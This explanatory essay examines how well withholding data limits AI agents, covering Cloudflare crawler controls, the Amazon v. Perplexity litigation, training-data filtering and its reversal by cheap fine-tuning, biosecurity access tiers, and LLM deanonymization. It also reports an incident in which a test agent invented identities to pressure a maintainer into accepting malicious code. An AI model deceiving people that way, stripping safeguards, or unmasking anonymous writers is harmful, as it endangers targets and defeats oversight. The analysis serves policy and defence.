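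The news site may still lose readers who would have discovered it through an AI service. Lee and Becker think this matters most to small sites, whose main problem is obscurity. Some search companies use one crawler for both search and model training. A small site then has to accept both or risk disappearing from search results, a choice Lee and Becker call a Faustian bargain.

In July 2026, Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on free plans, separate controls for three kinds of automated visitor. It also announced default settings for new domains, which took effect on 15 September.

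| Category | What the software does | Default on pages with advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Indexes pages to answer questions later | Allowed |
| Agent | Visits to do something for a person, usually in real time | Blocked |
| Training | Collects material to train models | Blocked |

A crawler with several purposes must satisfy the rules for all of them. An owner who blocks training therefore also blocks Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers unless the owner opts out, which gives those companies a reason to run separate crawlers. Lee and Becker justify the default by arguing that an advertisement shows the owner meant a person to see the page.

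PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* points out that the default puts the tools people use to compare products in conflict with the sites those tools have to read. It adds that site owners don't yet have an opt-out directive for agents, so they can only block them. Checkout pages usually carry no ads, so under this default an agent might still be able to buy a camera after losing access to the reviews that would have helped it choose one.

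The default affects only agents that Cloudflare recognises, and site owners can change it. The default also gives agents' operators another reason not to identify themselves. Lee and Becker note a similar problem among crawlers, where established search companies' advantage encourages newcomers to be evasive. Cloudflare sells bot controls and runs a marketplace where crawlers pay for access, so it can profit whether a site blocks crawlers or charges them.

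### Charging for access

That marketplace, Pay-Per-Crawl, dates from July 2025. A site's owner sets a price for each request. A crawler that requests a page without agreeing to pay receives the price and the standard web error code 402, "Payment Required". It can then repeat the request and accept the price.

At one cent a page, a million pages would cost $10,000, almost 14,000 times as much as solving the proof-of-work puzzles, and the site would receive the money. But charging works only if the site can refuse crawlers that don't pay, and an undeclared agent that passes for a person gets the page free, as a person would. The existence of a marketplace is therefore weak evidence that crawlers are paying.

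A company can also sell a licence to its data, as Yelp does with its reviews and business listings. The licence can specify, for example, whether the buyer may keep copies of the data or train a model on it. These terms affect the price of each use. A buyer who pays one cent for a page and may store it can show it to a thousand users for a thousandth of a cent each. If the licence forbids storage, the buyer has to pay every time it shows the page.

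Prices exclude poor users before they exclude a well-funded operator. Suppose a site charges one cent a page, and someone's agent reads 40 pages to compare kettles. The comparison costs 40 cents, so a user who can spend $5 a month can afford about a dozen. A company that expects to make $50,000 from copying a million pages pays $10,000 and keeps $40,000. To make the copying unprofitable, the site would have to charge more than five cents a page. Each comparison would then cost the user over $2, and the monthly budget would cover only two.

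The site could instead give every person 100 free pages a month and charge for the rest. That would protect most individual users, but only if the company couldn't claim the allowance 10,000 times under different names. The site would need something like proof of personhood to prevent this.

### Blocking a rival's agent

Some of the security reasons businesses give for refusing agents are sound. Engadget reports that Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, criticized agents that move money by using shared login credentials and reading customers' screens. He called these methods "not secure" and warned that customers who hand over their credentials could be responsible for what an agent does.

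A company may also want to keep its customers away from a competitor. Amazon blocks Muse and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. Meanwhile, Amazon's Buy for Me feature purchases products from other brands' websites. This is consistent if those brands have agreed to Buy for Me. Otherwise, Amazon is claiming a right to keep agents out of its own store that it doesn't grant to other stores.

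Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is advertising. It called Amazon's lawsuit a "bald attempt" to stop customers from using a shopping agent that does not see Amazon's advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. This explanation clearly serves Perplexity's interests, but it is plausible, because an agent told to find the cheapest suitable kettle has no reason to click on a sponsored one.

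A shop worried about security and a shop worried about competition would both block an agent, so the block alone doesn't show which motive matters more. A better test is whether the shop admits a rival's agent that meets the same security requirements as the shop's own agent. eBay's user agreement forbids buy-for-me agents that don't have eBay's permission, so the company can decide case by case. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has set conditions that any compatible agent can meet. Such an agent can fill in the checkout details and submit the order once the buyer confirms it, and the buyer takes over for any step that requires authentication.

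### Whose permission counts

Amazon's case against Perplexity has become the main American test of what the law adds to these barriers. It concerns Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit this. Perplexity went ahead, and it declined to have Comet's user-agent line show when the Assistant was active, a disclosure that would have let Amazon block it.

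Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon argued that customers can't give Perplexity permission that Amazon has refused. It also argued that Perplexity is responsible for what the Assistant does because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout, and said the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user tells it to do.

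Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, finding strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. According to Mondaq, she relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook had sued Power Ventures. Power Ventures had the consent of Facebook's users but kept sending messages through the site after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

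### The appeal court's reasoning

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote the opinion for a panel of three judges. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers had filed briefs, as had Mozilla and several civil liberties organisations. The full text on FindLaw sets out the argument in roughly four steps:

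1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and that word refers to a person or company. However advanced the Assistant is, it is a tool.
2. To access a computer means to enter the system itself or a part of it, such as a file or database. The question is therefore whether Perplexity used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers.
3. Perplexity's servers exchange pictures and instructions with the user's computer. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers.
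4. The user therefore accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

The judges added that the CFAA is primarily a criminal law, so courts must resolve real ambiguities in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. They distinguished the Power Ventures case because the court there had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether it had permission.

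The judges did not decide whose permission counts, because permission matters under the CFAA only once somebody has accessed the computer, and they went no further than the question of access. They also said that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and that their answer might change if Perplexity turned out to control the Assistant more closely.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but they considered this too abstract, especially since customers choose to use the Assistant. Amazon also cited security research, but only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

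McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as a better precedent than Chesney's order. In comments on the same page, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, is less sure that it will produce consistent results. He expects courts to examine exactly what each software provider does to help its users. If a provider does enough, the law will treat it as the party acting, but nobody has yet defined how much is enough, and companies will have to pay for expensive lawsuits to find out.

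Under the ruling, much depends on which computer sends the request. An agent that buys a kettle has the same effect on Amazon's store whether it runs on the customer's laptop or in its developer's cloud, but only the laptop agent clearly resembles the Assistant in this case. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta can't assume that the decision would protect it. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that designs in which the user's device contacts the website are less likely to cause problems under the CFAA.

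Developers who follow this advice will put more agents in customers' own browsers, where websites find them hardest to detect. For now, those agents are also the easiest to defend under this particular law.

### What has happened since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August decision in place.

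Amazon then filed a revised complaint in the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that was inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers. The appeal court based its decision on an agreed description of how Comet works, so the decision might not apply if that description was wrong in an important respect.

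At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge later dismissed parts of the revised complaint but let Amazon continue with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December), though Amazon still has to prove them.

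### Contracts and technical gates

A website that can't use the hacking law can still rely on a contract. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its decision does not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray list breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, in this case a server) as claims still available.

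An earlier case shows that such claims can succeed. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit held that copying public data was not unauthorized access under the CFAA. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake accounts. The case ended when both sides agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

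A contract is awkward to enforce when the customer, rather than the agent's developer, has accepted the terms. Amazon could take action against Comet users, but few shops want to sue their customers. Goldman worries that websites might write many more such restrictions, and that people could then break a contract by accident unless they checked every site's terms before visiting. He also sees why the law should respect a clear refusal, since a server's owner needs the power to turn away hostile visitors, and he doesn't think there is an easy answer.

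Ropes & Gray read a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, as suggesting that the CFAA best protects data behind a clear technical barrier, such as a login. A company with such a barrier can more easily show that an intruder had no right to enter. The law therefore helps owners who have already restricted access much more than sites that show their pages to everyone and object only to how some visitors read them.

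### Identifiable and anonymous operators

Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most jurisdictions only a person, company or other body that the law recognises can owe duties or pay damages. A court therefore has to trace an AI agent's actions to somebody it can hold liable, such as the agent's user, the developer of its model or the institution that deployed it. That can be difficult even when everyone involved is known, as the argument over who "accessed" Amazon shows.

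The law changes an operator's calculation by adding an expected penalty. If *L* is the loss from a successful lawsuit and *q* is the chance of suffering it, an attempt pays only when

*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *L*

The data broker in the earlier example expected $500,000 in revenue for a fixed cost of $100,000. Let *L* be $500,000, the damages in the hiQ case. A well-known company that would probably be caught and lose might put *q* at 90%. This raises its expected cost by $450,000 to $550,000, which is more than the expected revenue. For an anonymous operator who puts *q* at 0.1%, the expected cost rises by only $500, leaving an expected profit of almost $400,000.

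Perplexity is about as easy to identify as an operator can be, so Amazon could contact its chief executive and sue, and the judge could order the company to destroy data. A court can also compel a company to disclose records of what its servers did, which a website can't learn from its own traffic. The law can restrain a known company even when the website's technical checks miss its agent.

None of this works well against someone who runs an agent under a false name from another country. The website may not know that an agent visited, let alone whom to sue. Higher damages make little difference when *q* is close to zero. Even if damages were $50 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying them would add only $50,000 to the broker's expected costs, and the attempt would still be profitable.

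Courts and governments can sometimes act against anonymous operators through the companies those operators depend on. An agent needs a computer to run on, a network connection and usually a way to pay, and the firms that provide these can be identified. They can close an account after a complaint or a court order. But the operator may already have copied the data by then, and can open another account elsewhere.

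## What agents can do without the protected data

Even when technical barriers, prices or lawsuits keep an agent away from data, they achieve little if the agent can do the same harm without it. If a company protects its customer list, for example, a fraudster's agent can still assemble a list of likely victims from social media.

An agent may have four substitutes for data that somebody withholds:

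- knowledge that the model acquired in training
- copies of the data that someone else holds
- facts that it can infer from public data
- information that people give it when asked

How much an agent can do without the protected data depends on what the data is. Software picks a cryptographic key at random, so an agent can't work it out from other information. A scientific finding describes something that another laboratory could measure again, and often somebody has already published it. Personal facts fall in between. Nobody can work out a stranger's name by reasoning alone, but most people leave traces of themselves online.

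### Removing knowledge from the training data

Training leaves a great deal of factual knowledge in a language model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, and an agent can use that knowledge without a network connection. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen questions and answers, but users of an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, can remove the screening. They can also undo training that taught the model to refuse, usually with a few hundred steps of *fine-tuning* (further training on a small, specialised collection of text).

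In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous facts by filtering their training data. They focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested models' knowledge of it with questions on related but fairly harmless material. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then used software to flag every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A looser version used a second program to check the documents flagged in the final phase of training and keep the harmless ones. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

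A model can beat chance on the standard test of this knowledge without having the knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not lower their performance on unrelated subjects. But the unfiltered model had only modest knowledge, because the researchers stopped training once it scored about 50% on the standard test.

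The filtered models also showed substantial resistance throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words and fragments of words) of text on the subject. Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

The filter did not help when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An agent with a web browser can often find such an abstract itself. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

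This experiment doesn't show that a filtered model with a browser could replace an expert, because finding an answer in a single abstract is much easier than combining scattered sources into a workable plan. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model contributes little. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent can search for longer and read far more than most people would. Removing knowledge from a model therefore limits an agent mainly when somebody also keeps the documents out of its reach.

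Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the unwanted text, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents loses good text.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise knowledge from a few documents. If they are right, removing some of a model's training data could not make it unable to deceive or persuade.

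### Copies held elsewhere

Someone who has a copy of the removed data can also train the knowledge back into a model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this on models that learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They trained models of five sizes without viral proteins. These models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins but about as well on others, and the largest models lost the most. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed data until they scored as well as unfiltered ones, which cost only about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. The scores came from statistical prediction tasks, which are a long way from making anything dangerous.

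Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They assume 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models still resisted fine-tuning at that point, so the true cost may be higher. The cost is still unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money.

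These estimates cover computing and assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the main constraint. Their fine-tuning text and test questions came from a collection of fairly harmless material that cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise to assemble.

Some kinds of biological data are so easy to obtain that leaving them out of a model's training hardly limits an attacker. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found more than ten million distinct sequences from human viruses in a public repository and used some of them to fine-tune the model. In the easiest case, less than one hour on a single processor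 restored its ability to predict sequences that were closely related to the new training data but not part of it. Much longer fine-tuning helped only a little or not at all with more distantly related sequences, so an attacker needs either the missing data or something quite similar.

Developers can make it harder for a model to relearn filtered material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training with steps that pushed a model away from medical text. Reteaching the model then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Their model had a billion weights, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for much larger models. If the same factor applied to the $80 in the protein study, the cost would rise to $1,600, which might deter a merely curious person but not a serious attacker.

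Copies are also a problem for commercial data. Every company that buys a licence to store a database is another place it can leak from, and mirror sites offer copies of public pages such as eBay's listings.

### Graded access to biological data

Withholding data is most likely to work if nobody has released it yet. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of control for newly created pathogen data, based on how much the data would be likely to help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. At higher levels, data providers would check users' identities, limit downloads and record who downloaded what.

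For especially sensitive data, researchers would send their code to run in a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already analyse medical records this way through OpenSAFELY. If someone trained a model on the most hazardous data, its weights would have to stay inside too, because releasing them could also release much of what the model had learned from the data. The checks have to cover what many results reveal together, as in any system that releases answers instead of records.

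Keeping data in one place greatly reduces the number of possible leaks. Suppose ten laboratories each hold a copy and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak within five years is about 64%. With a single copy and the same annual risk, it is about 10%. The single copy would attract more attackers, but its owner could also spend more on protecting it.

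The proposal is strongest when combined with filtering. Data controls don't affect a model that has already learned from the data, and filtering fails if attackers have the data that was left out. If developers exclude the data from training and its owners keep it from attackers, attackers would have to produce their own before they could retrain an open-weight model. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this would make such models safer to release. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal. She supports access for legitimate researchers but opposes posting data where "no one can track who downloads it".

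Access to the models can also have levels. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recommends stricter conditions for riskier tools. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users who want advanced capabilities. Vetting works only while a company keeps the model on its own servers, so it doesn't help with models people can download.

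Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a serious doubt about their scheme. It assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence, to acquire the most worrying abilities. Some existing models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and if larger models can infer the rest from unrestricted data, the controls would protect the wrong files. The results from Wei and colleagues suggest that such inference is still limited between distant groups, but they tested only one moderately sized model. NTI says it is still unclear how broad the restrictions would have to be. Broader ones would leave fewer gaps but burden far more research unrelated to weapons.

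*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the objection that restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But scientists need the data most in the first days, when officials may not yet have recognised the outbreak as significant. The exception would have to take effect very quickly, perhaps before anyone was sure it was necessary.

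Even a well-run scheme would stop only some attackers. A report from the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, concludes that limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, but that states and other well-resourced groups could get around them, for instance by running their own experiments. RAND therefore recommends combining access controls with systems to detect misuse.

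### Identifying people from public posts

A forum can encrypt its members' names and email addresses and still publish enough for an agent to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. They used a language model to summarise each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for someone who fitted the summary.

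The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to guess in the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator could use the same clues but might need hours for each person. Few anonymous writers were worth that much effort, which used to protect most of them.

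An agent can identify an anonymous writer by combining facts that are harmless separately. Suppose the writer lives in a city of a million people and mentions being a vet (one person in 2,000), having grown up in Norway (one in 500) and playing the cello (one in 100). If these traits are independent, the city has about 500 vets, about one of whom grew up in Norway. Adding the cello leaves about a 1% chance that someone else in the city shares all three traits. Related facts narrow the search much less. For example, learning that a vet owns a stethoscope rules out almost nobody.

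Lermen and colleagues measured this effect with people who discussed films on Reddit. They split each person's posts into two profiles and used their system to match the profiles, with a threshold that kept 90% of its matches correct. It matched about 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The Hacker News result probably overstates the danger to people who try to stay anonymous, because someone who links to a LinkedIn profile may be careless about other details too. A smaller, more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists. It found nine, got two wrong and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers judged these matches themselves, since nobody had confirmed the scientists' identities.

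An agent that names the wrong person 10% of the time is still accurate enough to be useful to an advertiser or a secret police force, but its errors can hurt many innocent people. If a government used it to name 100,000 anonymous critics, about 10,000 of the names would belong to someone else.

Websites can limit bulk downloads of posts, and AI companies can watch for people who use their models this way. Lermen and colleagues doubt that the companies will catch much, because the work consists of ordinary requests to summarise, search and rank. Encrypting the membership database wouldn't help either, since the agent uses only what members have posted publicly.

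### Asking people

An agent can also ask someone for what it lacks. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents gathered public information about people and used it to write deceptive emails. Recipients clicked the links in these emails about as often as links in emails that human experts wrote.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* described a test of an agent with open internet access and its misuse filters switched off. The agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

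An agent can defraud or persuade people without secret data if it has a way to reach them, such as an email address or a comment form. Private details can make a fraud more convincing, so withholding them helps somewhat. Suppose each message costs a fraudster one cent and one recipient in 1,000 loses $200, so the average message brings in 20 cents. If better privacy cut the success rate by three quarters, the average would fall to five cents, and the fraud would still be profitable. Limiting how many messages an account can send would contain the fraud more effectively, but it wouldn't stop an agent that needs to send only one well-chosen lie.

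### Tasks that need a permission

An agent can move money out of a customer's bank account only if the bank's computers accept the instruction. That requires the customer's authorization, however much the agent knows about banking and the customer. A software update likewise needs a signature made with the publisher's private key if customers' devices check for one. Neither studying the program nor reading everything the publisher has written helps an agent produce that signature.

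| What the agent is trying to do | What it needs | What withholding achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Explain published science | Knowledge in the model or on the web | Very little |
| Defraud or persuade someone | A way to contact them | Makes some attempts less convincing |
| Identify an anonymous writer | Enough public posts | Little once the posts are public |
| Retrain a model on restricted data | The data or something similar | Raises the cost, and may stop attackers with few resources |
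| Move money from an account | The bank's acceptance of the instruction | Blocks the transfer unless the agent obtains or bypasses authorization |
| Sign a software update | The publisher's private key | Blocks the signature unless the agent can use the key |

Besides stealing a credential or exploiting a software flaw, an agent without permission can persuade or trick someone who has permission into acting for it. A customer may send money herself after a convincing phone call. A maintainer may approve malicious code, which the project then signs with its genuine key. In such cases the cryptography works as intended, but security depends on one person's judgement. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that security specialists responded to the AISI incident by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

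Requiring a second approval can help considerably. If an agent could fool any one reviewer 5% of the time, it would fool two independent reviewers only 0.25% of the time. Most of this improvement disappears if the second reviewer tends to trust the first. Both should therefore examine the code itself and not count praise from strangers' accounts as evidence.

Withholding access works best when a system will not act without a particular key or permission, and when only a few people hold it and they are hard to fool. Payments, software releases and changes to medical records can meet these conditions. Withholding new, specialised data can also delay its misuse if only a few institutions hold copies. Withholding access does little against an agent that needs only published knowledge or a person willing to listen to it.
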